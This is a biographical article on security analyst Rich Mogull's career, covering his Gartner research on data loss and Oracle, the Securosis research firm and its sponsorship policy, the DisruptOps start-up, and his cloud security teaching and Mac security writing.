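# Rich Mogull's career in security, from Gartner to the Cloud Security Alliance

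## Who is Rich Mogull, and what did he do at Gartner?

Rich Mogull is an American security analyst who specializes in data security and cloud security. He spent about seven years at Gartner, a large American technology research and advisory firm, and left on 24 August 2007 to run his own research firm, Securosis. His research there led to DisruptOps, a start-up that sold cloud security software. FireMon, another security company, bought DisruptOps in September 2021, and Mogull became FireMon's senior vice president of cloud security. Since autumn 2025 he has been Chief Analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA).

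The Cloud Security Alliance's page *Rich Mogull* lists these posts in the same order, without dates. The profile *Rich Mogull* on The Org, a site of company organisation charts, puts him at Gartner from February 2000 to August 2007, at FireMon from April 2022 to September 2025, and at the CSA from October 2025. Profiles like this can be wrong, and the FireMon start date is seven months after the purchase, but the Gartner end date matches what Mogull wrote at the time.

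Cloud computing means renting computing, storage and software from a provider such as Amazon Web Services instead of running one's own machines. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a non-profit that does research and publishes guidance on cloud and AI security, and offers certificates. Mogull worked with the CSA long before he took a job there. In *Cloud Risk Thoughts*, a 2009 post on the Securosis blog, he asked for public comment on a note about risk for the next revision of the CSA's Security Guidance.

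### What an industry analyst does

An industry analyst studies a market and its products and advises buyers and sellers. The analyst talks to buyers about their needs and problems, attends briefings from vendors (the companies that sell the products), and writes research notes for paying clients. Gartner (2006) reported having 10,000 client organisations. Its clients included chief information officers in companies and government agencies, as well as technology companies and investors.

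So the same firm takes money from buyers and from some of the vendors whose products those buyers are considering. A hospital choosing between a dozen security products can't test them all, and an analyst's opinion is worth paying for only if a vendor can't buy it. Gartner's rules to protect its independence include the *Content Compliance Policy*, which requires vendors that advertise their inclusion in certain reports to print a disclaimer about objectivity.

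Rules of this sort also limited what Mogull could write on his personal site. In a January 2007 post there, *Securosis Blog* (2007), he called a colleague's book really good but added that he was "not allowed to endorse anything". A few weeks later he told readers that he could no longer cover technology on the blog at all. Some restrictions protected what Gartner sold, rather than concerning vendors. In *Top Five Steps to Prevent Data Loss and Information Leaks* (2006), he explained that he would publish a new idea about data security through Gartner, "since that's sort of what pays the bills", and that expanding on it for free would be a conflict of interest.

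### Before Gartner

In *Fundamentals of Crowd Management* (2011), Mogull recalled starting in security at 18, on the event staff at the University of Colorado in Boulder and with Contemporary Services Corporation, which managed most of the Denver venues. By 21 he was running security at the university and supervising for the company, at events that drew from under 100 to over 100,000 people. At a large stadium show he might have had 500 people working for him.

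The post is mostly practical advice, and its main rule is to calm things down, because the crowd always outnumbers the staff. Mogull preferred using unarmed staff of about the same age and background as the audience over using police, who escalate a situation just by being there. He also compared crowd work with IT security, since both need several layers of people with different specialities.

He had drawn on the same experience in September 2007, in a Securosis post titled *Tying Security To The Business*. Before an event, he wrote, his team would walk round the building and work out every way in, including climbing the walls, and how hard each would be. His basic security programme for a company follows the same steps. The company decides what matters, asks who would gain by stealing or breaking it, looks at how it's protected, finds the holes, and blocks them until blocking costs too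 much. In his view, the frameworks and metrics in the profession's documents are there to help with this, and he included himself among the people who had written too many of them.

Mogull spent four years on a Navy scholarship for student officers, then became a paramedic instead of going on active duty. In another post on that page, he drew on his scholarship years to argue that companies should study military security but not copy it, because companies have a different mission and culture. For example, he said military-style data classification doesn't work outside defence, intelligence and government.

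His computing jobs before Gartner are harder to establish. The CSA and Securosis biographies and TechTarget's *Rich Mogull* all say that he administered systems and networks, built web applications, managed software development at the University of Colorado and worked for himself as a consultant. Their wording is nearly identical, so they amount to one account, probably his own, and none of them dates the jobs. Mogull wrote on the *Securosis Blog* in early 2007 that he had run a "reasonably successful" consulting and development business, closed it when something better came up, and joined a company that Gartner later acquired. After a short stint in consulting there, he became an analyst.

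Mogull was a research director by about the start of 2005, when Datamation quoted him on data leaks, and a research vice president by August 2006. He was also research co-chair of the Gartner Security Summit, the firm's conference for people who run corporate security.

### The research on data leaks

When Mogull left Gartner, he told the blogger Rob Newby (2007), in *Interview with Rich Mogull*, that data security had been his main focus for more than five years. In those years, companies spent most of their security money on keeping attackers out of the network. Datamation reported Gartner's estimate that more than 80 percent of high-cost incidents happened when data from inside got out. Mogull added that most leaks came from accidents or poor business processes.

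The tools he recommended were called content monitoring and filtering, and later data loss prevention (DLP). They inspect traffic leaving the company's network, such as email, instant messages, file transfers and webmail, and raise an alert or block the message when it breaks a policy. Jander (2006), in *Content Filtering Options Proliferate*, gives an example of the kind of case they're meant for, in which a hospital administrator means no harm but breaks privacy rules by emailing a list of patients to another department.

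Mogull explained how DLP tools differ from simpler filters in a guide he began in September 2007, on the Securosis page headed *Update Your WordPress Blog Immediately! New Exploit Tool Released*. A simple filter checks who sent a message and to whom, whereas a DLP tool opens the content. It can unpack a zip file, find a Word document inside, find a PDF inside that, and recognise one paragraph from a protected document.

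His best-documented piece of Gartner research is a list of five steps against data loss, which Gartner put out as a press release in August 2006. Mogull later wrote that it came directly from a research note of his, one of the firm's more popular ones on security. The steps were:

- monitor and filter outgoing content;
- encrypt backup tapes, and possibly mass storage;
- secure workstations, restrict home computers and lock down portable storage;
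- encrypt laptops, preferably the whole drive;
- monitor activity inside databases and send alerts about anything unusual.

He and his colleagues recommended the second step even though they doubted that many lost tapes ever led to fraud. A company that loses a tape can't know whether someone will misuse the data, so it has to assume that the data is exposed, and encryption removes that problem.

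Gartner claimed in the release that companies could prevent the majority of such incidents, but gave no figures to support this. The claim depends on Mogull's view that most leaks are mistakes, because he acknowledged that the filtering tools "won't stop all malicious activity" and that a knowledgeable attacker could get round them. A year later he still thought real protection against such attackers was at least a few years away. The 80 percent figure describes where the data went, so it doesn't show how many of the leaks were mistakes.

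Buyers also found the tools harder to use than vendors had suggested. Eric Ouellet, a later Gartner analyst, said in CIO Australia's *Too many data-loss prevention tools become shelfware, says Gartner* that organisations often paid a lot for components they hadn't fully deployed two or three years later. Mogull had earlier told Datamation that companies should start small, with their most important data, and expand from there. He said a limited deployment started at $20,000 to $50,000. After leaving Gartner, he blamed part of the trouble on misunderstanding. Vendors had first marketed the tools as an alarm for escaping data, he said in SC Media's *Data driven*, but their real use was protecting content more generally.

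His last documented work at Gartner dealt with a related problem, employees using their own phones, webmail and social networks at work. In a press release from Gartner (2007), he said that banning these technologies was "increasingly difficult, and impractical". The release recommended clear policies, encryption on approved mobile devices and the same content monitoring tools.

### The Oracle advisory of January 2006

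Mogull's most widely reported judgement at Gartner was about Oracle, whose databases many of the world's largest companies rely on. Oracle had a strong reputation for security and had run an advertising campaign around the word "Unbreakable". On 17 January 2006 it released its quarterly Critical Patch Update, a bundle of fixes for security flaws across its products.

Press reports disagree on how many fixes there were. Naraine (2006), in *Oracle Plugs 82 Database, Server Holes*, counted 82, while Kotadia (2006), in *Oracle no longer a 'bastion of security'*, gave 103. Evers (2006), in *Oracle fixes pile of bugs*, listed flaws by product that add up to 103: 37 in the database products, 17 in Application Server, 20 in Collaboration Suite, 27 in E-Business Suite and Applications, and one each in PeopleSoft and JD Edwards software. But the Oracle security specialist Pete Finnigan (2006), in *January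 2006 Critical Patch Update Oracle security patch is released*, found that Oracle had listed some flaws under more than one product. He counted five repeats in the Collaboration Suite list and eight in the E-Business Suite list, which reduces the total to 90. He also saw repeats under Application Server but didn't count them, and eight there would give exactly 82. So there were very probably 82 separate flaws, and 103 is the total with repeats included.

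Mogull published his advisory on Monday 23 January. "Oracle can no longer be considered a bastion of security", he wrote, pointing to the 37 flaws in its database products. Many were easy to exploit, and some were potentially exploitable remotely. Nobody had yet mounted a mass attack on Oracle systems, but he saw no reason to assume that nobody would. Administrators had grown slow to patch because they trusted Oracle and kept its databases deep inside their networks. Some couldn't patch at all because they were running old versions that Oracle no longer supported.

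He told them to do four things, which Kotadia lists:

- shield the systems at once with firewalls, intrusion prevention and similar technologies;
- apply the available patches as fast as possible;
- use other tools, such as activity monitoring, to catch unusual behaviour;
- press Oracle to change how it managed security.

Mogull added that shielding alone wouldn't be enough because Oracle gave out too little information for anyone to shield completely, as Network Computing's *Gartner Bashes Oracle Over Security* (2006) reported.

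That lack of information was his main complaint, which he explained at more length to Vaas (2006) in *Gartner Disses Oracle Security*. Oracle often fixed flaws without describing them, to avoid helping attackers. Mogull thought this was "archaic", since attackers would take the patches apart and find the flaws anyway. Customers had to judge the risk to their own systems from only Oracle's summary of it, which he called "patronizing". He said Oracle had a great product, with security features years ahead of its competitors', but he couldn't rate it highly as a secure product while Oracle's disclosure was so poor.

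Oracle replied in an emailed statement, which Kirk (2006) reported in *Oracle denies researcher's security claims*. The company said it had started a quarterly patch programme, was using Fortify's code-scanning software to improve quality, and was always evaluating its processes. None of this really responded to the advisory. Oracle had been on the quarterly schedule since November 2004, according to SC Media in *Analyst: Oracle not on the ball*, and had announced the Fortify deal in December, according to a news report that security curmudgeon (2005) forwarded to a mailing list. The statement, as Kirk quoted it, also did not address the complaint about disclosure.

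Duncan Harris, Oracle's senior director of security assurance, had offered a better defence three days before Mogull published. He told Vijayan (2006), in *Q&A: Oracle exec says users get enough flaw info*, that the count was high partly because Oracle listed the flaws its own staff found, while other vendors might fix theirs silently. His group discovered about 75 percent of the flaws it handled. This is a fair point, and it means that the 82 fixes alone are weak evidence of how secure the software was. But Harris also admitted that Oracle had taken more than 800 days to fix one of the flaws, and he expected similar cases for the rest of 2006.

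Outsiders mostly shared Mogull's concern, though some were less alarmed. The security firm Imperva, which had found one of the flaws, complained that customers had no recommended workaround while they waited for the patch. The researcher David Litchfield told Kirk that Oracle had spent four years issuing patches for another flaw and that none had worked. He published a workaround himself, but Harris objected that it would break other Oracle products and give attackers a starting point. The alert service Secunia rated the January update only "moderately critical", while a US Department of Energy bulletin, redistributed in AusCERT's *January 2006 Oracle Critical Patch Update* (2006), rated the risk as high.

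Mogull seems to have been right about disclosure. Symantec raised its global threat level after the update because attackers might use the fixes as a blueprint, which Evers reported it usually did after a patch release. If attackers can learn about the flaws from the patches, keeping quiet about them mainly hurts customers. But the mass attack had not happened by 26 January. Symantec had lowered its threat level again by then, and no exploit for the new flaws had appeared.

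### Why he left

Mogull announced his resignation on 24 August 2007 in *Going Where the Weather Suits My Soul* (2007). He wrote that Gartner had taken "a young unknown hothead" and taught him how to write, how to present, how to defend his analysis and "how to analyze in the first place". He largely credited the firm for any success he had in the industry, and had nothing bad to say about it apart from the usual gripes of a long-term employee.

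Mogull left Gartner because he felt unchallenged and thought he had gone as far as he could as an analyst. He told Newby a few days later that he had met his goals and didn't want to move into management. He was 36 and thought that if he was going to take a risk, he should do it then.

He had begun looking for a job in about February, but soon decided that he couldn't do it properly "while maintaining my integrity as an analyst". He didn't say why, but presumably many of the likely employers were vendors he covered. An analyst hoping for a job offer from a company has a reason to go easy on it, and even if he doesn't, his clients can't tell. So he "resigned without a parachute" first, with enough money from the sale of his old flat to manage without a salary for a while.

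Around February, he also had to stop writing about technology on his own blog. He didn't name this as a reason for leaving, but he was plainly glad to be rid of the rule and told readers he could now "write without restriction". That evening he was the founder, owner and only employee of Securosis, with a few contracts from friends in the industry and no firm idea of where it would lead.

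## How did Securosis work, and how did DisruptOps grow out of it?

Mogull started Securosis as a blog in August 2006, while he was still at Gartner, to see what blogging was like. The site has changed databases several times since, and in *Changes 2026* (2026) he and Chris Farris, who now works with him, could only narrow the date of the first post to 7 or 20 August. Securosis became a company on 24 August 2007, with Mogull as its only employee.

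Securosis published its research for free and had to earn money in other ways. In *Introducing Securosis Plus* (2010), Mogull wrote that he had a non-compete agreement from Gartner and so "sort of needed to give everything away for free anyway". He also said that one of his main goals in leaving was to be free to share his work with people who weren't Gartner clients.

### The partners

Adrian Lane, the former chief technology officer of IPLocks, joined Securosis in June 2008. Mogull wrote in *Adrian Lane Joining Securosis* (2008) that this doubled the full-time staff. Mike Rothman, a former analyst at the research firm META Group who ran a one-man firm called Security Incite, nearly joined the same year but took a job elsewhere just before the final paperwork. He joined as president on 4 January 2010, and Mogull stayed on as chief executive. Rothman called the deal a full merger in *Securosis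 + Security Incite Merger FAQ* (2010).

The three worked together for almost ten years, until Lane left for Bank of America in December 2019. In *Saying Goodbye* (2019), he recalled friends telling him that Securosis would never survive against Gartner and the other big firms. He wrote that it had produced some 15,000 blog posts and hundreds of research papers. His count of papers is probably too high, since Mogull had counted around 100 three years earlier.

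Rothman left Securosis gradually. After DisruptOps was sold in 2021, he went to Techstrong, and in December 2023 he joined his stepmother's family business, which imports sour candy. He wrote his last column for Securosis in June 2024, when he still planned to teach a few classes a year. Mogull and Farris, a cloud security consultant who had earlier worked on cloud systems at CNN, say Rothman moved into the candy business full-time in 2025. By July 2026, Farris had joined Securosis as a "somewhat full-time consultant".

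### Who paid, and for what

Mogull listed four kinds of work in *About Securosis* (2007): papers, webcasts and talks; strategy advice for vendors; advice for companies that buy security products; and evaluations for investors. By 2010 clients could also pay a retainer for ongoing access to the analysts. Like Gartner, Securosis took money from both buyers and vendors.

Unlike Gartner's papers, Securosis papers were free for anyone to read. Vendors paid for licences, which typically lasted a year, to distribute a paper with their own branding added. A vendor could put its copy behind a registration form to collect the names of possible customers, while Securosis kept a free copy on its own site.

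A vendor that pays for a paper will want the paper to suit it. Mogull had a simple answer within two weeks of starting the company. In *Securosis, The Company, Is Up And Running* (2007), he wrote that he developed sponsored webcasts on his own, and that the sponsor could use the result as it was or walk away, in which case he might not get paid. Securosis later turned this into a full policy called Totally Transparent Research. For a licensed paper it works like this:

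1. A vendor proposes a topic, or an analyst offers one from the firm's own research plans. The vendor sees an outline of the positions the paper will take.
2. If the vendor is interested, the analyst starts writing. Nobody has paid anything yet.
3. The analyst posts the research on the blog in parts. Anyone can comment, but vendors have to identify themselves, and the prospective sponsor has to comment in public like everyone else.
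4. The analyst defends the text against the comments or changes it, then compiles the posts into a paper that acknowledges the main commenters and names the licensees.
5. The vendor gets three days to review the finished paper. If it doesn't want the paper, it pays nothing, and Securosis can publish without a sponsor or find another one.

The papers also avoid discussing particular vendors and products, with very rare exceptions. This probably does more for objectivity than the comments do, because a recommendation is what a vendor would most like to buy. It also makes the papers less useful to someone choosing between two products. The comments help because a reader who compares the posts with the final paper can ask why a finding has changed. Readers still have to trust that nobody lobbied in private, because the blog wouldn't show it.

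The policy does less to protect the choice of subject. An analyst who gets paid only if the sponsor accepts the paper has a reason to write papers that sponsors will accept. Companies that make a type of product are unlikely to license a paper arguing that most companies don't need it. So vendor money could affect which papers Securosis wrote without changing the content of any of them. Securosis could afford some unsponsored papers because it had other income, but part of that income came from consulting for vendors, which doesn't go through the public process.

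The process also needs readers who comment. When Mogull and Farris rebuilt the site in 2026, they dropped comments, citing spam and the risk of running WordPress, and admitted that comments had "effectively been shut off for years". An important part of the policy can't have worked as described during those years. They now post drafts on the blog with a link to a Google Doc where people can comment, as Securosis has done for its new series on AI. This restores some outside criticism, but the old policy promised to keep comments indefinitely as a record of how the research developed, and comments in a shared document are easier to lose.

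### Two pieces of research

Project Quant, from 2009, was a good test of the process because its sponsor, Microsoft, had an interest in the results. Jeff Jones of Microsoft asked Securosis for a way to measure the costs and effectiveness of patch management, the work of installing software fixes across an organisation. Microsoft's customers have to do a lot of this work. In *Announcing Project Quant* (2009), Mogull promised a "radical" version of the usual process, with all the materials on a public site and competing vendors invited to take part. He also wrote that Jones hadn't asked for a sales tool, and Galli repeated the remark to Microsoft's readers in *Project Quant* (2009).

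The resulting model divides patching into 10 phases and 40 steps, with over a hundred measurements. Securosis also surveyed about 100 organisations. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft-sponsored Project Quant survey finds patch management expensive, immature* (2009), more than 40 percent had an informal patching process or none, 68 percent didn't measure how well they deployed patches, and a quarter didn't test patches before rolling them out. Forty percent relied on user complaints to find out whether a patch had worked. The exact percentages don't mean much with so few volunteers, but the true picture was probably worse, because Securosis had recruited mainly through groups interested in patching and metrics. The team later announced on the website Hackers for Charity that it was releasing the anonymised survey data so others could check the analysis.

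The Universal Cloud Threat Model came fifteen years later and began as a joke. A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and how they would do it, and this one includes Mogull's cat in its list of threats. In *New Accidental Research Release* (2024), Mogull explained that he had put the name into a conference proposal to make fun of exotic research on cloud attacks, when nearly every real attack was "the same 3 things over and over". He and Farris then spent two hours on a call about the slides and decided they had a paper.

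The paper's main claim is that most attacks on cloud customers are untargeted. Attackers scan everyone for the same few mistakes and often don't know whose account they have entered. Cloud computing makes this easier because customers control everything they rent through a management interface that is open to the internet, where a traditional company would keep such controls on an internal network. Even a small customer is worth attacking, since its account can run expensive machines at its expense. Farris and Mogull (2024), in *The Universal Cloud Threat Model*, describe five common attacks:

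- copying or altering data that the customer has left public;
- hijacking machines to mine cryptocurrency or send spam;
- using stolen login details to delete or encrypt data and demand a ransom;
- breaking into an exposed machine and moving from there to others;
- taking over a web address or storage name that the customer has abandoned but still points to.

They advise dealing with these before worrying about skilled attackers who target you specifically, even if you're a bank. As a rule of thumb, not a measurement, they say these make up 90 percent of the attacks on 90 percent of organisations. They cite figures from Google's incident response teams for early 2023, in which more than 60 percent of compromises involved problems with credentials (passwords, keys and the like), 19 percent involved wrong settings and only 2.4 percent involved vulnerable software. These figures support putting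 credentials first, but they don't show how many of the attacks were untargeted.

In Shostack + Friends' *The Universal Cloud TM*, the threat modelling specialist Adam Shostack called the model really useful but had several criticisms. The list of attacks reflects the kind of clients its authors work with, though he thought it would "probably" apply more widely. The model's formula for deciding what to fix first multiplies how easy a weakness is to find, how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it could do. His best point is that this leaves out how much work the fix takes, which a small team needs to know.

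### The $500 mistake

Mogull had already experienced the second attack on that list. In January 2014, Amazon Web Services (AWS) emailed him a warning that his access key, the pair of codes a program uses to log in to AWS, was publicly visible on GitHub, a site where developers share code. He wrote about it on Securosis under the title *My $500 Cloud Security Screwup*.

Mogull kept the key for the program he was publishing in a separate file, which he did not upload to GitHub. But he did upload a small test file that still contained the key, in a line he had disabled and forgotten. He estimated that attackers found it within about 36 hours of his creating the project. They started ten extra large machines, five in California and five in Ireland, which ran for 72 hours and cost about $500.

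At first he wondered whether someone was out to embarrass him. He shut the machines down, examined a copy of one of their disks and found cryptocurrency-mining software. He concluded that attackers were searching GitHub for any keys they could find and hadn't singled him out. He couldn't trace what they had done in the account, because AWS didn't yet offer its activity log in the two regions they had used. Investigating and cleaning up took him 45 minutes. Amazon later reversed the charges without his asking, and Pope retold the story on AWS's security blog in *An Instructive Tale About Using IAM Best Practices*. Others ran up larger bills. iTnews' *AWS urges developers to scrub GitHub of secret keys* reports that Luke Chadwick was billed $3,493 for unauthorised activity, which AWS refunded.

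Mogull blamed himself for not turning on billing alerts, missing the key when checking his code, and not restricting what the key could do. The alerts and restrictions were already on his to-do list, but even as a specialist he hadn't got round to them. A large company has thousands of such settings and many people changing them.

Software can check settings like these continuously. It could have flagged the missing alert, the unrestricted key and the ten large machines in places where he did little work. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped him from publishing the key, because preventing that requires a tool that scans code. Farris and Mogull recommend such scanning, and getting rid of permanent keys where possible so there is less to leak.

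The code he was uploading was a demonstration of automated cloud security, which he had developed from work for a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Eight years later he said that DisruptOps had started as a demo he "hacked together" at the last minute for Black Hat. So DisruptOps very likely grew out of the program that leaked his key.

### From Trinity to DisruptOps

The partners told the first half of the DisruptOps story in *Security is Changing. So is Securosis*, a Securosis post that seems to date from early 2016. Mogull had gotten into hands-on cloud work by building the exercises for a Cloud Security Alliance course. Around 2013 he noticed that clients and students kept describing the same unsolved problem, how to automate cloud security. No vendor had an example he could show at conferences, so he wrote some code himself, and audiences asked for more. In about 2014 the partners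 began using their own money to build a full product, which they called Trinity.

The partners expected to raise their first outside money easily from successful friends. People liked the demo, but the partners wouldn't move to the San Francisco Bay Area, couldn't live on a founder's usual pay and didn't want to go the normal venture capital route. By the summer of 2015 their options had fallen through. In a 2016 Securosis post for the blog's tenth anniversary, Mogull called it "emotionally crushing" to run two companies and see one of them fail. He also admitted that, although the firm was built on giving its research away, he had published less about the cloud than he could have, partly to give Trinity and the firm's cloud consulting an edge.

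The second attempt worked because other people ran the company. In October 2018 Rothman told Shimel, in *DevOps Chat*, that they had spun the technology out of Securosis about a year and a half earlier. They brought in Jody Brazil as chief executive and Brandy Peterson as chief technology officer. Brazil had co-founded the firewall management company FireMon and had been its chief executive. Mogull became vice president of product.

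DisruptOps sold what it called guardrails, which are rules that the software checks and enforces in a customer's cloud accounts. Older security tools scan a network from outside to infer each machine's settings. Mogull told Kerner (2018), in *DisruptOps Aims to Improve Cloud Security With Guardrails*, that in the cloud you can instead get the exact current settings from the provider's programming interface. Software can also change the settings through the same interface.

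Suppose an employee opens a server to the whole internet to get some work done and forgets to close it. A scanner would add this to a long list of problems for somebody to fix, whereas DisruptOps could change the server's firewall rule so that only the company's own network addresses could reach it. That would remove most of the danger and probably let the employee carry on working, which is why Mogull preferred the word "guardrails" to "blockers". Rothman said there were 50 to 60 of these guardrails at launch. Others closed public storage, made sure accounts required a second login step, set up backups or cut spending on unneeded machines.

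Two customers praised DisruptOps's product in press releases, but neither gave any figures, so it is hard to judge how well it worked. In the launch release, the security chief of Lookout, an early customer, said that it would let his teams "move fast while being secure". Another customer later said it was like adding a security engineer to each team for much less money.

This time, investors were willing to back DisruptOps. Rally Ventures led a first round of $2.5 million, which Silicon Prairie News' *St. Louis-based DisruptOps raises $2.5 million seed round* (2018) dates to 20 July 2018, though the company didn't announce it until October. In March 2020, Drive Capital and Rally invested another $9 million, according to Startland News' *DisruptOps raises $9M Series A with serial entrepreneur, cyber security veterans* (2020).

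Mogull kept running Securosis as a separate business, so he was researching and advising on cloud security while helping to sell a cloud security product. In 2007 he had thought that even looking for a job was incompatible with being an analyst. He was open about having both roles, but Totally Transparent Research was designed to deal with a sponsor's interests, and its rules don't cover a product that the analysts own.

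### Who founded it, and when

FireMon bought DisruptOps on 8 September 2021, and Brazil returned to run the combined company. FireMon (2021) announced that Brazil had "founded and built" DisruptOps. SiliconANGLE's *FireMon buys DisruptOps and welcomes back its former CEO* (2021) also describes Brazil as the founder of both companies. Neither source mentions Mogull or gives a price, so we can't tell from them how well the founders and investors did.

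Mogull's claim to be a founder is still sound. DisruptOps named him, Rothman and Lane as co-founders at its launch, three years before its sale. Dark Reading's *Startup Spun Out of Securosis Secures $2.5 Million Seed Investment* (2018) described the company as the three men's "brainchild". FireMon's chief operating officer, Eberhart, also called him a co-founder in *Cloud Security Pioneer Rich Mogull Joins FireMon Team*. The fairest account is that the Securosis partners had the idea and built the prototype, and Brazil led the company that turned it into a funded business.

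The founding dates differ for a similar reason:

- Silicon Prairie News gives 2014, which is about when the partners started building Trinity.
- The Org has Mogull as founder from April 2015, the year in which they were looking for investors.
- Rothman's account puts the spin-out in about spring 2017.
- Channel Futures' *FireMon Acquires Cloud SecOps Provider DisruptOps, Co-Founder Rejoins Company* has Brazil leaving FireMon in late 2017 and founding DisruptOps after that.

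The last two dates can't both be exactly right. Spring 2017 is the better date for the start of the company that FireMon bought, because Rothman was there and was speaking only a year and a half later. The project began about three years before that.

### At FireMon

Mogull, who had been an adviser to DisruptOps, joined FireMon full time as a senior vice president seven months after the sale, so The Org's start date is right. He told Eberhart that he had seen the opportunities and didn't want to just watch. According to Rothman, Mogull's job was to lead FireMon's Cloud Defense product.

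In the same interview Mogull said that separate teams own the network, the servers and the security in a data centre because someone has to control the physical equipment. In the cloud, anyone with a high enough credit card limit can create thousands of servers and networks, so a central security team can't approve everything. He wanted that team to write the rules and handle the big incidents. Software would detect a broken rule within moments and alert the people who own the system, with a suggested fix or a button that applies it. The security team would see the same alert and check that somebody had dealt with it.

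Mogull drew on his years as a paramedic to explain why you can't assume people will change their behaviour to suit your technology. He gave the example of a patient who is having a heart attack and refuses to go to hospital. Telling the patient's spouse that they'll need a good funeral home by bedtime, he said, works better than arguing for an hour. An alert with a one-click fix relies on the same idea, since a busy developer is more likely to press a button than to read a policy.

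Mogull was still chief executive of Securosis while he worked at FireMon, according to a 2025 conference biography. He kept that post until he left for the Cloud Security Alliance in autumn 2025.

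## What has Mogull taught, and what has he written for the public?

Mogull has taught cloud security since about 2010, mostly through the Cloud Security Alliance and at the Black Hat security conference. Since 2007 he has also written about security for Apple users in TidBITS, an online publication that has covered Apple for 36 years.

### Cloud security courses

The CSA's main document on how to secure cloud computing is its Security Guidance, now in its fifth version. Mogull recalled in *Why I'm Joining CSA* (2025) that he began editing the Guidance just after the CSA started and was later the lead author of versions 4 and 5. He also built the class for the Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge (CCSK), the CSA's certificate for people who work in cloud security. He credited the CSA with "completely changing the course of my career".

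This is Mogull's own account, but it predates his new job. His 2019 Black Hat speaker biography described him as the main designer of the Cloud Security Alliance training class and primary author of the then-latest Guidance.

He also created the CSA's Cloud Security Maturity Model. A maturity model describes a security programme in stages, so that an organisation can work out where it stands and what to do next. For example, a company whose staff check their cloud settings by hand would usually be at a lower stage than one where software checks them continuously. Mogull had complained in 2007 about the number of frameworks, and this model adds another, but its stages help a company with a long list of good practices decide where to start.

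Mogull taught cloud security and incident response at Black Hat for over ten years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Incident response means working out what an attacker has done and getting them out. He taught it with Will Bengtson for the last few of those years. In a Securosis post advertising the 2024 class, he wrote that teaching forced them both to document their best practices and make them simple enough to explain. The class covers CloudTrail, the Amazon activity log he didn't have when he investigated the break-in he suffered in 2014.

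Mogull offers Cloud Security Lab a Week (CloudSLAW), a series of practical exercises, as a free alternative to Black Hat classes, which cost money and take place once a year. In February 2025 he opened a Patreon page where readers can pay to help fund the series. He estimates that he has trained many thousands of security professionals in all.

### Writing for Apple users

One of Mogull's first articles for TidBITS, *How Leopard Will Improve Your Security*, appeared on 22 October 2007, shortly before Apple released Leopard, a new version of the Mac operating system. Two weeks later he told Securosis readers that he tended to publish his less technical Mac articles in TidBITS. A Portuguese-language Mac blog noted in January 2008 that he had just made the arrangement official. By the end of that year TidBITS was calling him its Security Editor, a title he still holds.

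The Leopard article shows how he wrote for people outside his field. He picked Time Machine, Apple's backup program, as the biggest security feature, though Apple hadn't listed it with the others. He explained that security includes still having your data when you need it, and that his own backups had already saved him three times that year.

Library randomization came next, and it is much harder to explain. Suppose a programmer forgets to limit how much data a program will accept. An attacker can send too much, so that the extra data spills into other parts of memory and replaces a legitimate instruction with the attacker's own. The attacker then wants to use the operating system's commands, which used to sit in known places in memory. Leopard was supposed to scatter them, so that a flaw like this would be hard to exploit even after someone found it. In *Latest TidBITS Article Posted* (2007),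 Mogull admitted to his more technical readers that he had taken "some liberties" with the explanations.

Mogull called Leopard perhaps the most significant update for security in the history of Mac OS X, but he based this on Apple's feature list and said the features were still unproven. Three months later he wrote that Apple had never finished most of them.

That later post, *On My Curious Relationship With Apple And Security* (2008), also explains what he hoped to achieve by writing for Mac users. He used Macs almost exclusively, but thought Apple's view of security was stuck in 2001. He could wait for Apple to offer him a job, look for flaws himself, which he said he was bad at, or attack the company in public until it dismissed him as a "raving loon". He decided instead to give Apple credit for what it got right, teach its customers about what it got wrong, and hope they would pressure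 the company.

An anonymous commenter challenged Mogull to name one researcher whom Apple had ignored or mistreated. He replied that he knew of multiple flaws Apple had mishandled, but that the people who reported them had trusted him not to disclose them. This is a reasonable answer, but his readers couldn't check it, and he admitted that such cases "taint my analysis".

### Did Mac users need antivirus software?

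In the same discussion, Mogull distinguished security, which is how well a system can resist attack in theory, from safety, which is how likely an attack is to harm you in practice. He thought Macs were less secure than Windows XP but safer, because few people attacked them.

In his best-known advice to Mac users, published in TidBITS in March 2008, Mogull argued that the average Mac user didn't need antivirus software. Fewer than 200 known malicious programs targeted the Mac, and many of those worked only on old versions of the system, while Windows users faced hundreds of thousands. Even on favourable estimates, antivirus software caught only 85 to 95 percent of known malicious programs, and it slowed the computer down. He made exceptions for people who took risks online, had to follow a company policy, or might pass viruses on to friends with Windows. He also argued in *Do Mac Users Need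 Antivirus?* (2008) that the risks didn't justify the loss of performance.

He expected this to change, and used an argument from Adam O'Donnell of the security company Cloudmark to explain when. Criminals want to infect as many computers as they can for their effort. Windows offers more targets, but more attacks on it fail as its defences improve. If those defences stop four attacks in five and Macs have no defences, Macs become equally attractive once they make up one computer in six, because a fifth of the other five sixths is also one sixth. This matches the 16.6 percent threshold that O'Donnell calculated, according to a column published by USENIX, a computing association.

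That November, Apple updated a support page that seemed to recommend antivirus software, then removed it when the press noticed. Intego, which sells antivirus software for Macs, pointed out that Apple had called the page old despite changing it on 21 November. Mogull's interpretation, in *Apple Antivirus Thing* (2008), was that someone had only updated the version numbers in a 2007 list and had written it badly, which would fit both facts. Apple's statement didn't settle the question, because Apple praised the Mac's built-in protection but added that antivirus software "may offer additional protection".

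Attackers targeted Macs sooner than O'Donnell's threshold suggested. In April 2012, a malicious program called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs, when Macs made up only about 11 percent of computers. It was disguised as an update to Adobe's Flash player and exploited a flaw in Apple's version of Java that had been fixed in other versions in January.

In January 2011, Mogull published "Apple's Security Past Defines Its Future", a discussion of Mac security. *Macworld's Mythical Beast Likes Rich* records that the Macalope, a Macworld columnist, liked it. That August, in *Lion Security* (2011), Mogull wrote that obscurity was no longer Apple's main defence. Apple had sold over 220 million iPhones, iPads and iPod touches, so it was now directly exposed to attack.

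Mogull's 2008 advice on Mac antivirus software was sensible at the time, but its main reason, that fewer than 200 malicious programs existed for the Mac, no longer applies. His other reason may still hold. He doubted that desktop antivirus software would help much even once Mac attacks became common, and whether he was right depends on how good the products are now.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

Apple had also been slow to pass on a fix in 2008, before Flashback. On 8 July that year, dozens of vendors released fixes for a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as tidbits.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky had discovered the flaw by accident, and Mogull helped him with the initial communications and the coordinated release. Mogull disclosed his role in a note to *Apple Fails to Patch Critical Exploited DNS Flaw*,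 an article he wrote with Glenn Fleishman for TidBITS.

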